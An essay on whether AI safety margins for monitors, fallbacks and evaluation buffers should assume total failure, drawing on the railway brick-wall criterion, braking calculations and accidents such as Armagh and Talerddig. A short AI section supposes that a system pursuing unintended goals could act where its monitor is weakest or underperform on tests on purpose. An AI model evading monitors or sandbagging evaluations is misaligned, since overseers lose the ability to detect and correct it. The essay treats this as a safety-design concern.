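# Should AI safety margins assume total failure? The railway brick-wall criterion applied to monitors, fallbacks and evaluation buffers

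## The railway rule and the AI margins it is compared with

The brick-wall criterion requires a train to be able to stop short of the train ahead even if that train stops instantly, as though it had hit a wall. The resulting gap between trains is a safety margin, a deliberate allowance between normal operation and the point at which harm occurs. It is generous because trains rarely stop that way. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) must set similar margins and, as on the railway, decide how much to rely on a component that usually works. For instance, they must estimate how much damage an AI system could do if the program monitoring it missed everything, or decide how far short of a dangerous ability a test result should trigger precautions.

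Railways need such a rule because steel wheels grip steel rails poorly. The textbook *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) gives the friction between them as about an eighth of that for road vehicles, so a train can brake with only about an eighth of the force available to a road vehicle of the same weight. Its stopping distance may be much longer than the driver can see. A driver who sees the tail lamp of a stationary train may already be too late to stop, so something other than the driver's sight has to keep trains apart.

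### Minutes between trains

Early railways kept trains apart by time. Under time-interval working, staff waited a fixed number of minutes after one train left before sending the next, assuming that the first had kept moving. Captain H. W. Tyler, a government inspector whose report on an 1861 collision survives in Igniting the Flame of Unity's *1861 Clayton Tunnel*, thought the method worked tolerably well when trains ran at similar speeds, the line was quiet and drivers could see well ahead. But even a long interval could fail. Tyler recalled an accident at Straffan in Ireland, where a passenger train broke down and a goods train running half an hour behind hit it, killing 15 people.

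The best-known failure came near Armagh, in the north of Ireland, on 12 June 1889. Major-General C. S. Hutchinson investigated it for the British government, and Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* reproduces his report. A Sunday-school excursion of 15 vehicles and about 940 passengers, most of them children, left Armagh at 10.15 behind an engine with little power to spare. At 10.33 it stalled just below the top of a long climb. The rule on that line required ten minutes between passenger trains. The staff allowed more than twice that, sending the next train at 10.38 or 10.39, but this did not prevent the accident. By then the excursion had been standing on the same track for five or six minutes, and the rule did not require anyone at Armagh to find that out.

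The railway clerk in charge, James Elliott, decided to take the train over the summit in two portions. The crew uncoupled the front five vehicles and left the other ten on the slope, held by one hand brake and some stones. When the engine moved back slightly before starting, it bumped the ten vehicles, which then ran downhill for a mile and a half. The crew of the second train saw them some 500 yards off and slowed from about 25 miles an hour to about five before the runaways hit at about 40. Hutchinson counted 78 dead by 8 July; The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster* gives the eventual toll as 88.

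As a second line of defence, the company's rule book required a guard to walk back 1,200 yards from a stopped train to halt anything following. At a brisk four miles an hour, that walk takes about ten minutes, which is the whole interval between trains. At Armagh nobody had set out, because Elliott meant to see to it after dividing the train.

Hutchinson's report attributed the collision to the brake on the rear portion, which someone had either not fully applied or had released, rather than to the time interval between trains. He believed that an automatic brake, which applies itself when a train parts, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. Holding the second train until the line was clear would only have "considerably mitigated" it, because that train would have been standing at Armagh and the runaways would have lost speed on the easier ground before reaching it. Armagh is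 therefore weaker evidence for the reform that followed than its fame suggests. It is still strong evidence against the time-interval rule, because the staff kept the rule with minutes to spare and the track was not clear.

### Proof that the line is clear

The idea for the reform was already a quarter of a century old. In June 1864 a special train full of racegoers returning from Ascot ran into the back of another that had stopped at Egham station, killing five people (Osborne, *In England, a serious railway collision kills five*). According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the railway's traffic manager told the inquest that there would not ordinarily be "the slightest danger" in a five-minute interval between trains. Colonel Yolland, an inspector for the Board of Trade, the department that oversaw railway safety, disagreed and wrote that no train should leave a station until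 the station ahead had telegraphed back that the line between them was clear. An interval of space, if kept, would prevent such collisions, which could happen even when everyone observed a time interval.

Block working divides a railway into lengths of track called blocks, and normally only one train may occupy a block at a time. The next train waits until a person, or in later systems a device, confirms that the previous train has left. The confirmation has to cover the whole train, so trains carry a marker on the last vehicle for staff to look for. If the front five vehicles of the Armagh excursion had reached the next station, the ten left on the hill would still have occupied the block.

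Yolland also saw that companies held back for commercial reasons, preferring the risk of paying compensation to the certain cost of new equipment. In July 1889, according to Hansard, a member of Parliament was still asking whether the company that ran the Armagh line worked only 23 of its 518 miles by block. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, passed eleven weeks after the accident, let the Board of Trade order any company to adopt the block system on its passenger lines.

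Proof that a line is clear can be false. In the Clayton Tunnel collision, which killed 23 people, station staff had sent off three trains at gaps of about three and four minutes, despite a five-minute rule. But the crash happened inside a tunnel with telegraph protection, after one signalman wrongly reported that the second train was out and the other waved the third one in. Igniting the Flame of Unity reports that Tyler blamed the equipment more than the men, because a single telegraph needle served both tracks and could not be left pointing to "line blocked", so the signalmen had to rely on memory. That arrangement had worked safely for eight or nine years.

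### The brick wall

A block system shows where the train ahead is but not what it might do next, so the brick-wall criterion assumes the worst possible stop. Pitts and Hinman, in *Augmented Block Guidance*, a paper on automated city transit from the early 1970s, describe it as an established requirement for passenger systems running on their own tracks that there be no collision even if a failed vehicle "stops instantly". They also describe the requirement of fail-safe design, under which any failure in safety equipment must leave the system in a state known to be safe. Emery (2009), in *Reducing the headway on high-speed lines*, cites a real case of a nearly instant stop, the derailment at Eschede in Germany, where a high-speed train struck a bridge pillar and went from 200 kilometres an hour to rest within a couple of metres.

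Engineers distinguish train spacings by how far they assume the train ahead will travel before it stops. Absolute braking distance assumes it will not travel at all, so it is the full distance the following train needs to stop. Relative braking distance is shorter because it assumes the train ahead also needs some distance to stop. Pachl defines it as the difference between the two trains' braking distances, and adds a safety margin to either spacing. If the following train needs 1,000 metres to stop, the leading train needs 800, and the safety margin is 100, absolute spacing is 1,100 metres and relative spacing is 300.

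Fixed-block and moving-block systems both satisfy the brick-wall criterion. In a fixed-block system, the track is divided into set lengths, and the following train must allow for a whole block on top of its braking distance. With blocks of 1,000 metres, the gap in the example grows to 2,100 metres. In a moving-block system, the protected stretch moves with the train, so the gap can shrink to the absolute braking distance plus the margin. Spacing trains by relative braking distance does not meet the criterion, and Pachl observes that if the leading train has an accident, the second has no chance of stopping in time. Relative spacing is also a problem where the line divides, because the points (the movable rails that steer trains one way or the other) need time to shift and lock between trains. Until they have locked, the second train must keep its full braking distance from them, whatever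 the first train is doing.

Shorter spacing reduces headway, the time or distance between one train and the next, so a line can carry more trains. A railway that keeps a larger margin gives up that extra capacity. Some freight railways already use relative braking distance to attach and detach helper locomotives on the move. *Railway Virtual Coupling* (2023), a survey of control techniques, describes a much more ambitious use, in which trains run one behind another at relative braking distance while exchanging data by radio. The European research initiative Shift2Rail added the idea to its plans in 2015, and the brick-wall rule is still being challenged half a century after Pitts and Hinman wrote.

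### The AI margins

Many AI systems now write and run code, send messages and change files. The people who deploy these systems put protections around them, and have to consider what happens when a protection fails.

A monitor is a person or program that watches an AI system's inputs, reasoning or actions and can raise an alarm or block them. Banks similarly use software to check each card purchase and hold unusual ones. If a thief makes three purchases before the bank freezes a stolen card, the bank loses the value of all three. The equivalent measure for an AI system is "actions before halt", the number of actions it takes between its first harmful action and being stopped.

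A fallback is the backup that takes over, or the safe state the system enters, when an AI system or one of its safeguards stops working. For example, a shop can take cash when its card reader breaks. But a power cut might stop the card reader and also lock the electric till. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables or overloads several protections that were meant to be separate.

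The other two margins concern what a model can do, rather than what it has done. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. An evaluation buffer is the distance below that threshold at which a test result triggers action. Parents similarly lock a medicine cupboard before their child can reach it, because the child may grow or find a chair. The buffer has to allow for growth in the model's ability between tests and for the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the ability a test brought out and the ability others could bring out later, for example with better instructions or tools.

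Set beside the railway, the parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Railway | Monitors and fallbacks | Safety tests and evaluation buffers |
|---|---|---|
| Train ahead, which may stop dead | The safeguard people rely on, which may do nothing | The test people rely on, which may miss what a model can do |
| Following train | The AI system, still acting | The model's usable ability, still growing |
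| Stopping distance | Actions before halt, and the harm they do | Ability gained or uncovered before stronger safeguards are in place |
| Line capacity | Work the system may do quickly and without review | How early, and how freely, a developer can release a model |

The brick wall corresponds to a fully failed component. When sizing the margin, designers assume this component contributes nothing, however reliable it usually is. Giving a monitor credit for catching most harmful actions corresponds to using relative braking distance. A rule's design failure is the specific failure, or set of failures, that it requires a system to survive. For the railway, it is one train stopping instantly. Aviation, nuclear power and other industries have chosen different design failures.

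### Where the comparison is weak

Braking obeys known physics, and engineers can restage a railway failure and measure it. Ten days after Armagh, Hutchinson assembled a near copy of the excursion train, with the same engine, twelve of the same vehicles and weights in place of the passengers. The usual formula gave the engine a limit of about 186 tons on that slope, and the copy weighed about 185½. The train reached the top without trouble. When the crew divided it on the hill and bumped the rear ten vehicles, the single brake carriage held them. Hutchinson could therefore conclude that the brake had been strong enough and that somebody had failed to apply it properly or had released it. No comparably established formula predicts how many harmful actions an AI system will take once its monitor has failed. Developers can run trials, but the results depend on the task, the tools and the model,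 so last year's trial may be a poor guide to this year's system.

The other main difference is intent. An engine stalls by accident, but an AI system that has come to pursue something its developers never wanted might act where its monitor is weakest, or deliberately do worse on a test than it could. Reliability figures from normal operation would then be of little use, since a monitor that catches 99 of every 100 accidental errors may catch none of the actions chosen to get past it. Possible intent strengthens the case for assuming that a safeguard has failed completely, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability that it will fail. But poor measurement makes the resulting margin harder to size, because the stopping distance is itself a guess.

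Total failure is not always the worst case, either. At Armagh, the train ahead rolled back down the hill, which was worse than stopping. At Clayton, the false "out" message did more harm than silence would have, because the signalman had been holding the third train and let it go when he got the message. A monitor that wrongly passes harmful actions as safe could do similar damage if people rely on it and drop their other checks.

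Anyone setting a margin for a monitor, fallback, test or evaluation buffer therefore faces the same decision as a signalling engineer, but with worse data. They must decide whether to assume that the component has failed completely or to allow for the fact that it usually works, and whether the extra protection is worth the useful work lost.

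## Calculating a worst-case stopping distance

To apply the brick-wall criterion, engineers must calculate how much track a train needs to stop when several things have already gone wrong. For metros with moving-block signalling, they use a method called the safe braking model. It is part of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard 1474.1, which covers trains that report their own positions by radio. IEEE (2025) published the current edition in June 2025, replacing one from 2004. Rail Engineer's *Demystifying the safe braking model* explains the earlier version, based on a lecture Matthew Shelley gave to British signal engineers in June 2023.

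### The safe braking model

The control system gives each train a limit that it must not pass, and moves the limit forward as the train ahead advances. Onboard automatic train protection compares the train's speed with a curve of permitted speeds that falls as the limit approaches. If the train goes above the curve, it cuts the power and applies the emergency brake. The safe braking model gives the farthest point the train could then reach.

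The calculation starts with errors in position and speed. A train fixes its position when it passes a tag on the track, and between tags it measures distance by counting the turns of an axle. This measurement drifts if the computer uses the wrong diameter for a worn wheel, or if the wheel spins or slides. A one per cent error in the diameter puts the measured position out by 10 metres after a kilometre. Each position report is also slightly out of date when it arrives, because the train has kept moving. Engineers therefore assume that the following train is as far forward as these errors allow and is going faster than its instruments show.

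The next stage is the runaway, in which the train speeds up when it should be slowing down. The driver may have made a mistake, or the automatic driving system or motor circuits may have failed. The protection equipment takes time to detect the excess speed and trigger the emergency brake, and the motors take a little longer to stop pulling. Engineers assume the train's maximum acceleration and the worst gradient.

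The brakes then take time to reach full force, because air pressure has to rise and designers make braking start gently so that standing passengers don't fall. On a downhill stretch, the train may still be gaining speed during this time. It then slows at its full emergency rate until it stops.

Finally, engineers allow for the same measurement errors in the position of the train ahead by assuming its rear is as far back as it could be. On some railways they also allow for that train setting off in the wrong direction, as the ten detached vehicles did at Armagh.

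IEEE's *Guide for the Calculation of Braking Distances for Rail Transit Vehicles* (2009) divides the process into more steps, with separate entries for reaction time, the removal of power and a dead time before the brakes respond. Both methods add up the bad outcomes as though they all happened together, even where they could not. For example, engineers normally assume the train is empty during the runaway stage, because an empty train accelerates fastest, but usually assume the same train is packed with passengers during emergency braking, because a packed train is the hardest to stop.

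### The guaranteed emergency brake rate

The calculation depends heavily on how quickly the train slows once its brakes are fully on. The signalling supplier, the train supplier and the operator usually agree on a guaranteed emergency brake rate. This is the lowest deceleration they can rely on in emergency braking after one credible failure, at a stated level of grip between wheel and rail. The European Train Control System (ETCS), a common signalling system for main lines, has a similar quantity. *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), calls it the "guaranteed emergency brake deceleration".

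The credible failure is typically the loss of the brakes on one bogie, the wheeled frame under each end of a carriage. Engineers assume this failure happens on the shortest train the railway allows, because it removes the largest share of that train's braking. A two-car train with four bogies loses a quarter of its braking when the brakes on one bogie fail, while an eight-car train with sixteen loses about six per cent.

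Grip, or adhesion, sets a second limit. The adhesion coefficient is the greatest braking force a wheel can pass to the rail, divided by the weight on that wheel. Multiplying it by gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²) gives the train's maximum deceleration on level track with every wheel braking. According to Rail Engineer, the guaranteed braking rate is based on a minimum coefficient of about 0.1 to 0.14, which limits deceleration to roughly 1.0 to 1.4 m/s².

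Rails can be far more slippery than that. *Collision between passenger trains at Salisbury Tunnel Junction, Wiltshire* (2023), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), quotes industry guidance that puts adhesion at around 0.25 on dry rails, 0.15 on wet ones and as little as 0.015 on damp crushed leaves. Rail Engineer calls the word "guaranteed" a bit of a misnomer. Underground lines usually meet the assumption easily. On open stretches, operators have to manage the risk, usually by reducing normal braking from about 0.8 m/s² to perhaps 0.4 m/s². Trains then start braking earlier and are less likely to need the emergency brake.

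### A worked example

Suppose a two-car metro train is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) on level track. It normally brakes at 1.2 m/s², but one of its four bogies has lost its brakes, which reduces this to 0.9 m/s². The wheels that still brake need an adhesion coefficient of about 0.12, which is within the usual range. The train accelerates for one second before the protection equipment cuts the power, and its brakes take another 1.5 seconds to build up. For simplicity, its speed stays constant during the build-up and the brakes then come on fully at once.

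| Stage | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted acceleration: 1 s at 1 m/s² | 20 × 1 + ½ × 1 × 1² | 20.5 m |
| Brake build-up: 1.5 s at 21 m/s | 21 × 1.5 | 31.5 m |
| Emergency braking at 0.9 m/s² | 21² ÷ (2 × 0.9) | 245 m |
| Position error, both trains together | Fixed allowance | 20 m |
| **Total** | | **317 m** |

Normal braking from 20 m/s would take 20² ÷ (2 × 1.2), or 167 metres. The worst-case assumptions add 150 metres, almost doubling the distance.

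The weaker brakes account for the largest share, about 56 metres. The single second of acceleration adds about 45 metres, although the train covers only 20.5 metres during that second. The rest is added during braking, because the train is now moving at 21 m/s and stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Build-up adds 30 metres and position error 20. A metro could therefore shorten the gap more with better brakes than with better position measurement, which could remove 20 metres at most.

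These differences are small compared with the effect of grip. On damp leaves with a coefficient of 0.015, the same train could slow at no more than about 0.11 m/s² with three of its four bogies braking. The braking stage alone would grow from 245 metres to about 2,000 metres.

Engineers have to repeat the calculation for a range of speeds, because a slower train can overrun where a faster one would stop in time. Suppose the curve of permitted speeds follows gentle braking at 0.6 m/s². A train at 20 m/s crosses the curve 333 metres before the point where permitted speed reaches zero, and on the figures above it stops 16 metres short of that point. A train at 10 m/s needs only 114 metres to stop, but it crosses the curve only 83 metres before the point, so it stops 31 metres beyond it. Engineers also repeat the calculation every 2 to 10 metres along the line, so a 10-kilometre railway can need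 about 5,000 calculation points in each direction.

Some engineers think worst-case stopping distances are wasteful. Thurston (2011), in *A Proactive Approach to Train Control*, argued that they could be far longer than a train needs in the conditions it meets. The example of a train that is both empty and full supports this point. But a margin that is larger than necessary for the failures it covers can still give no protection against failures it omits.

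### Total failure ahead, partial failure behind

The safe braking model allows for the train ahead stopping in no distance at all, which no ordinary brake could achieve. It allows for only a limited failure on the following train, which loses the brakes on one bogie but keeps a stated minimum of grip.

Engineers could not apply the absolute standard to both trains. A following train with no brakes would roll on until drag stopped it, and on a steep enough downhill slope it would never stop, so no gap would be long enough. Assuming total failure is practical for the train ahead because the required gap is still finite, and many lines can run trains that far apart.

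Likewise, if an AI developer assumes that a monitor catches nothing, the margin depends on whatever else is supposed to stop the system, such as a shutdown command or a limit on its access. The developer then has to specify how badly that second mechanism might perform, and in what conditions. If it might also do nothing, the developer can't calculate how many actions the system could take before it stops.

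### Overlaps beyond signals

On lines with lineside signals, part of the margin is the overlap, a length of track past a stop signal that must be clear before a train may approach, so that a train that slightly overruns the signal does not hit anything.

Railways have sized overlaps in different ways. Britain settled on 200 yards, about 180 metres, in 1972 after a review of many past overruns, which Railway Technical's *Automatic Train Control* calls "a rather crude risk analysis". London Underground calculated its overlaps for each location, allowing for gradient, speed and braking. American railways leave a whole block empty, which wastes capacity but saves the cost of calculating and building each overlap.

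In the early 1970s, London Underground engineers also began to develop "braking within the overlap", which would let a train use some of the overlap for normal braking if automatic protection could confirm it was slowing quickly enough. Rail Engineer describes this as, in effect, the precursor of the safe braking model. It replaces some empty track with supervision, which is worthwhile as long as the brakes can slow the train as quickly as the supervising equipment requires.

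A train that slows at 0.88 m/s² can pass the signal at up to about 64 km/h and still stop within a 180-metre overlap. The 0.88 figure is the full braking rate, on good rails, of the type of British diesel train that overran at Talerddig, and the train that overran at Salisbury was very similar. At 0.35 m/s², a train can stop within the same overlap only if it passes the signal at up to about 40 km/h.

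### Two trains on slippery rails

On the evening of 31 October 2021, a train from London was approaching a red signal at Salisbury Tunnel Junction. The driver began braking at 86 mph (138 km/h), about 1,560 metres before the signal, and called for full braking six seconds later. On good rails, full braking from that speed takes about 840 metres, so the driver had nearly twice the necessary distance. But crushed leaves, just dampened by drizzle, coated the rails. The train ran about 200 metres past the signal and hit the side of another train at about 52 mph (84 km/h), less than a minute after a third train had cleared the junction. Fourteen people needed hospital treatment.

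An automatic safeguard, the Train Protection and Warning System, detected that the train was approaching the red signal too fast and triggered the emergency brake. This had no effect because the driver had already applied it. The emergency brake on these trains is no stronger than full normal braking, but it uses different controls in case the normal ones fail. The driver, the automatic safeguard and the backup controls all relied on the same grip between wheel and rail, so the leaves caused a common-cause failure.

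RAIB also listed late braking among the causes, along with the very low adhesion and the inability of the train's braking systems to overcome it. The driver normally started to brake at a bridge about a kilometre earlier, but that night chose a fallen tree as the marker and did not see it in the dark. Trains overrun signals and stations in the leaf-fall season but rarely collide, according to Rail Engineer's *Collision at Salisbury Tunnel Junction October 2021*.

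On 21 October 2024, ETCS was continuously supervising a train on a single-track line at Talerddig in Wales. The train should have stopped at a marker in a passing loop to let an oncoming train pass. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026) reports that ETCS applied full braking at 91 km/h, some 640 metres before the marker, and called for the emergency brake about six seconds later. The train passed the marker at 54 km/h, left the loop and ran down a 1-in-56 slope without slowing, although its brakes were still on. It hit the oncoming train 1,080 metres past the marker, and a passenger died. In a statement on the accompanying web page, RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026), the chief inspector called it the first fatal collision between trains in more than 25 years.

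The two trains needed similar braking rates to stop in time, and neither achieved them. The table uses RAIB's speeds and distances. The rates needed, and the rate achieved at Salisbury, are averages calculated from those figures, ignoring gradients.

| | Salisbury, 2021 | Talerddig, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at start of braking (Salisbury) or full braking (Talerddig) | 138 km/h | 91 km/h |
| Distance left to signal or marker | 1,560 m | 640 m |
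| Average rate needed to stop there | 0.47 m/s² | 0.50 m/s² |
| Rate achieved | about 0.27 m/s² | 0.29–0.39 m/s² in the loop; none on the slope |
| Overrun at collision | about 200 m | 1,080 m |
| Train's speed at collision | 84 km/h | 39 km/h |

At the rate it was slowing, the train at Salisbury would have needed roughly another kilometre to stop, so a standard overlap would have been too short.

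At Talerddig, the overlap was 81 metres. In 2009 the team installing ETCS had obtained an exemption from the usual 180 metres, arguing that constant supervision would prevent a train from running past the shorter overlap. A seven-page risk assessment covered the whole route without examining any particular place. It gave a maximum rate of two in a billion per train per hour for a train exceeding its permitted speed or distance. According to RAIB, this essentially amounted to claiming that no train under ETCS supervision could overrun the overlap.

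That claim depended on braking figures that assumed "normal" adhesion, which the standards of the time did not define. The standard for assessing overruns excluded those caused by low adhesion. In a 2010 document, Network Rail, which owns the track, explained that allowing for every level of adhesion would make the system "overly conservative in normal operation". Drivers would have to adapt in very slippery conditions.

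Some limit is unavoidable, since no railway could space every train for the worst leaf contamination of the year. RAIB criticised this limit for excluding ordinary autumn weather. It estimated the peak adhesion on the approach to the marker at 0.06, which was low but not exceptional there in October. At that level, this type of train has to drop sand on the rails to brake as the standard requires. The stopping distance had therefore come to depend on the sanding equipment, and RAIB found no evidence that any of the companies directly involved had recognised this.

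One or both of two electrical faults probably disabled the automatic sander that night. Staff had tested it the day before by pressing a button and watching sand come out, but the button's circuit bypassed both parts later found faulty. The driver did not use the separate emergency sander. RAIB's simulations indicate that a working automatic sander would have stopped the train before the marker or just past it.

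Restoring the usual overlap would have been a weaker remedy. At the braking rates it achieved in the loop, the train needed about 290 to 390 metres to stop after passing the marker, and the slippery slope began before that. RAIB thought that a detailed assessment of the site might have led to a longer overlap or a slower approach. It recommended that Network Rail review the assumptions behind its simple assessments on the route. The arithmetic of the margin mattered less than the assumption that the train would have enough grip, with or without sand.

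### A wreck on the next track

In January 2026, a train derailed at Adamuz in Spain, and a train on the adjacent track hit it. The brick-wall criterion could not prevent this collision because it protects only trains following on the same track and does not assume that a wreck will land in front of a train on the adjacent track.

A train travelling at 200 km/h and braking at a steady 1 m/s² takes about 56 seconds and 1.5 kilometres to stop. If a derailed carriage blocks its path any closer than that, the train will hit it even with perfect brakes and an immediate warning. To prevent such collisions by spacing alone, a railway would have to keep trains on neighbouring tracks a full braking distance apart as well. Trains could then no longer pass each other at speed, and the second track would lose most of its value.

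## What the full stopping distance costs in capacity

Keeping a full braking distance between trains on the same track reduces how many trains the line can carry. Engineers usually calculate this effect using the headway, which is the time between one train and the next passing a point. A two-minute headway allows 30 trains an hour, and cutting it to 90 seconds would allow 40.

### The headway formula

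For trains following one another on open track, the minimum safe headway is:

T = t + (kV/2)(1/a_f − 1/a_l)

- T is the time in seconds between the tail of the leading train passing a point and the front of the following train reaching it.
- t is the reaction time, the longest the following train could take to detect trouble ahead and apply its emergency brakes fully.
- V is the speed of both trains, in metres a second.
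- a_f is the lowest rate at which the following train might slow, in m/s².
- a_l is the highest rate at which the leading train might slow, also in m/s².
- k is a safety factor of 1 or more, which lengthens the braking part of the gap.

A train braking steadily at a rate a from speed V travels V²/2a before it stops. The formula subtracts the leading train's stopping distance from the following train's, then divides by V to convert the difference to time. The brick-wall criterion assumes that the leading train stops instantly, so its braking rate a_l is infinite and the term 1/a_l is zero. The formula then subtracts nothing for the distance the leading train would travel while braking.

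Suppose 100-metre trains run at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of one second, a safety factor of 1 and brakes that slow the following train at 1 m/s². Under the criterion, T is 1 + 10, or 11 seconds. Each train also takes 5 seconds to pass a point, so the line needs 16 seconds per train. If the leading train could never slow at more than 1.5 m/s², T would be 4.3 seconds and the total would be about 9.3 seconds.

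These are theoretical figures for plain line, where every train runs at the same speed and there are no stations or junctions. They show how the loss of capacity depends on what engineers assume about the leading train.

| Fastest the leading train might slow | Distance it travels while stopping | Time per train | Trains an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 133 m | 9.3 s | 386 |
| 3 m/s² | 67 m | 12.7 s | 284 |
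| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 15 s | 240 |
| Instantly | 0 m | 16 s | 225 |

Most of the capacity loss comes from no longer assuming that the leading train brakes normally. Once engineers allow for a wreck that stops within 20 metres, assuming an instant stop adds only one more second, so they would gain little by working out exactly how quickly a derailed train stops.

Choosing a lower value for a_l is difficult because engineers can measure how hard a train can brake, but a train that derails or hits something may stop much faster. *Analysis of Minimum Safe Headway for No Collisions*, a paper on automatic transit, recommends basing such choices on what the control system can do and on sufficient experience of failures.

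The capacity lost also depends on speed. Faster trains need more room to stop, but they take less time to travel their own length. *Simulation analysis of transmission-based signalling systems for metro applications* (Gill and Sadler, 1994) calculates that a moving-block line with 130-metre trains that brake at 1 m/s² has its highest capacity at about 60 km/h, where the braking distance equals the length of the train. Above that speed, capacity falls because the extra braking distance outweighs the time saved by travelling faster.

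### Saving time on high-speed lines

Emery calculated that braking accounts for about three-quarters of the minimum headway at 300 km/h, even for a train that slows at 1 m/s². The 2009 paper proposed a way to shorten the headway while still assuming the train ahead could stop instantly.

The proposal relies on the difference between normal and emergency braking. Conventional signalling on these lines leaves enough room for the following train to stop with normal braking. Emery assumed that a high-speed train slows at about 0.5 m/s² in normal braking and at least 0.8 m/s² in an emergency. From 300 km/h, those rates give stopping distances of about 6.9 and 4.3 kilometres. The extra 2.6 kilometres allow a gentler stop, but the train can avoid a wreck without them if its emergency brakes work as expected.

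Under Emery's scheme, a computer drives the following train and matches its speed to that of the train ahead. If the leading train brakes normally, it keeps clearing track as it slows, so the following train can brake normally too. If the leading train stops dead, the following train still has enough track ahead to stop with its emergency brakes. The scheme therefore uses relative spacing for ordinary braking but keeps absolute spacing for emergencies.

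| Minimum technical headway at 300 km/h | Fixed 1 km blocks | Moving blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional spacing | 120 s | 108 s |
| Emery's scheme | 81 s | 69 s |

The saving is 39 seconds with either kind of block, roughly the time a train at full speed takes to cover the 3.3 kilometres the leading train would need for its hardest normal stop.

Timetables need some slack on top of these minimums. Emery put the practical headway at three minutes with conventional spacing and two and a half under the scheme. This would raise the number of train paths, or timetable slots, from 16 to 19 an hour in each direction. A three-minute headway could in theory fit 20 trains an hour, but the planning guidance Emery used leaves about a fifth of the time free.

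Ordinary brakes allow the 81-second headway, but the 69-second headway requires a guaranteed emergency braking rate of at least 1.05 m/s². That rate requires eddy-current brakes, which slow a train with electromagnets held just above the rail. These brakes don't depend on wheel grip, but they heat the rails and can pull the track upwards.

Emery's scheme removes a reserve. In the 69-second version, the following train is expected to stop within about 3.3 kilometres. If its brakes achieved only 0.8 m/s², it would need another kilometre, which the conventional gap would have provided. Slippery rails, as at Salisbury, can weaken both normal and emergency braking. A railway that kept only the emergency distance would therefore need much better evidence about its emergency brakes.

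### The Cabintaxi dispute

The criterion has been most contentious in personal rapid transit, where small driverless cabins take a few passengers directly to their destination on a dedicated track. Stations are on sidings, so a stopped cabin doesn't hold up the others, and the spacing rule has more effect on how many cabins can run. Some supporters of personal rapid transit thought the railway criterion was ill-suited to it, especially since cars on a motorway don't follow that rule.

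Their best-known example was Cabintaxi, which two German companies tested on a track at Hagen from 1973. Popular accounts give its headway as 1.9 seconds under the brick-wall criterion and about half a second in tests. By those figures, the criterion would have reduced the line's capacity by nearly three-quarters. The original engineering figures suggest a smaller loss.

Hobbs, Heckelmann and colleagues (1977), in *Development/Deployment Investigation of Cabintaxi/Cabinlift System*, a joint study for the American and German governments, gave the headway for the three-seat cabin as 1.4 seconds at 10 m/s. The designers had allowed for a cabin stopping suddenly, for example because of a tree on the track. With emergency braking of 5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the headway formula gives 1.1 seconds between cabins plus 0.2 seconds for the length of a cabin, or 1.3 seconds in total.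 The study's 1.4 seconds is slightly more cautious and allows 2,571 cabins an hour.

The half-second in the tests was the gap between cabins, excluding the length of the cabin itself. Burger, in *Cabintaxi's Experience with Sub-second Headways*, notes that a half-second headway would be impossible for the 12-passenger version, because the vehicle was about 15 feet (4.6 metres) long. For the three-seat cabin at 10 m/s, a half-second gap would mean a headway of about 0.7 seconds. On that comparison, the criterion roughly halved the capacity.

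The tests also did not establish that the shorter gap was safe. Burger had a commercial reason to present them favorably, as president of the company that later promoted Cabintaxi, but wrote that the engineers had run cabins half a second apart only sometimes, to see how the system performed, and had never planned to operate it that way or put it through endurance tests at that spacing. Burger saw no reason it could not work, but thought that without a large test track, the only responsible approach was to shorten the gaps gradually.

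Evidence for longer gaps was much stronger. *Viability of Personal Rapid Transit in New Jersey* (Carnegie and Hoffman, 2007) reports that Cabintaxi vehicles covered more than 400,000 miles between 1975 and 1978, in the only fleet endurance test of that size with gaps under three seconds.

Even without the brick-wall criterion, the designers might have had to keep the same gap. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a case in which the leading cabin makes an emergency stop and the cabin behind has partly defective brakes. The leading cabin would stop in about 10 metres and the following one in about 20, so they would need to be 10 metres apart, plus an allowance for reaction time. They would need the same 10 metres if the leading cabin stopped dead and the following one had good brakes. To run the cabins closer together, the designers would have had to drop both the brick-wall criterion and the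 allowance for weak brakes. The gap was too short to cover both failures at once, which would have required 20 metres.

The spacing also depended on detecting the cabin ahead. Each cabin sent a signal back along a cable beside the track, and the cabin behind used the signal's strength to estimate the distance. If a cabin's transmitter failed, the cabin behind might not detect it and so might not brake, even with a gap long enough for an emergency stop. In 1977 engineers were still working on ways to detect cabins with failed transmitters.

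The criterion still left Cabintaxi with a useful capacity. Carnegie and Hoffman put the average occupancy of a private car on an urban trip at 1.63 people. At that occupancy, 2,571 cabins an hour would carry about 4,200 passengers, within the hourly range of 3,000 to 7,000 that most American light rail systems carried at peak times. The German government ended the programme in 1979 because of budget constraints, before the planned public system in Hamburg was built.

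### Virtual coupling

Virtual coupling would apply the same argument to full-size trains, running them in radio-linked convoys at relative braking distance. The first train obeys conventional signalling. Each train behind it receives the speed and position of the train in front and continually recalculates how closely it can safely follow.

The result depends heavily on the braking rates in that calculation. *Railway Virtual Coupling* describes a formula, used by two research groups, that assumes both trains brake at the same rate. If they are also running at the same speed, their stopping distances cancel out and leave only a fixed safety margin. With equal rates, the headway formula gives 6 seconds per train in the earlier example instead of 16. But if the leading train then slows faster than the following one, the gap shrinks.

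*A learning model predictive control for virtual coupling in railroads* (Vaquero-Serrano, Borrelli and Felez, 2025) tested a controller that learns from previous runs in simulations of metro, regional and high-speed convoys. The controller reduced energy use while keeping speed and travel time about the same. The calculation used a separate maximum braking value for each train. The leading train's value is still limited to what its brakes can do, so the calculation doesn't cover a derailment that stops it faster.

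Trials of virtual coupling on real track have run at lower speeds than most of the services it is meant to help. Vaquero-Serrano and colleagues cite early implementations at up to 60 km/h (reported in 2021) and up to 80 km/h (reported in 2024). Braking at 1 m/s², a train needs about 250 metres to stop from 80 km/h and about 3.5 kilometres from 300 km/h, so the potential saving is much greater at speeds well above those in the trials.

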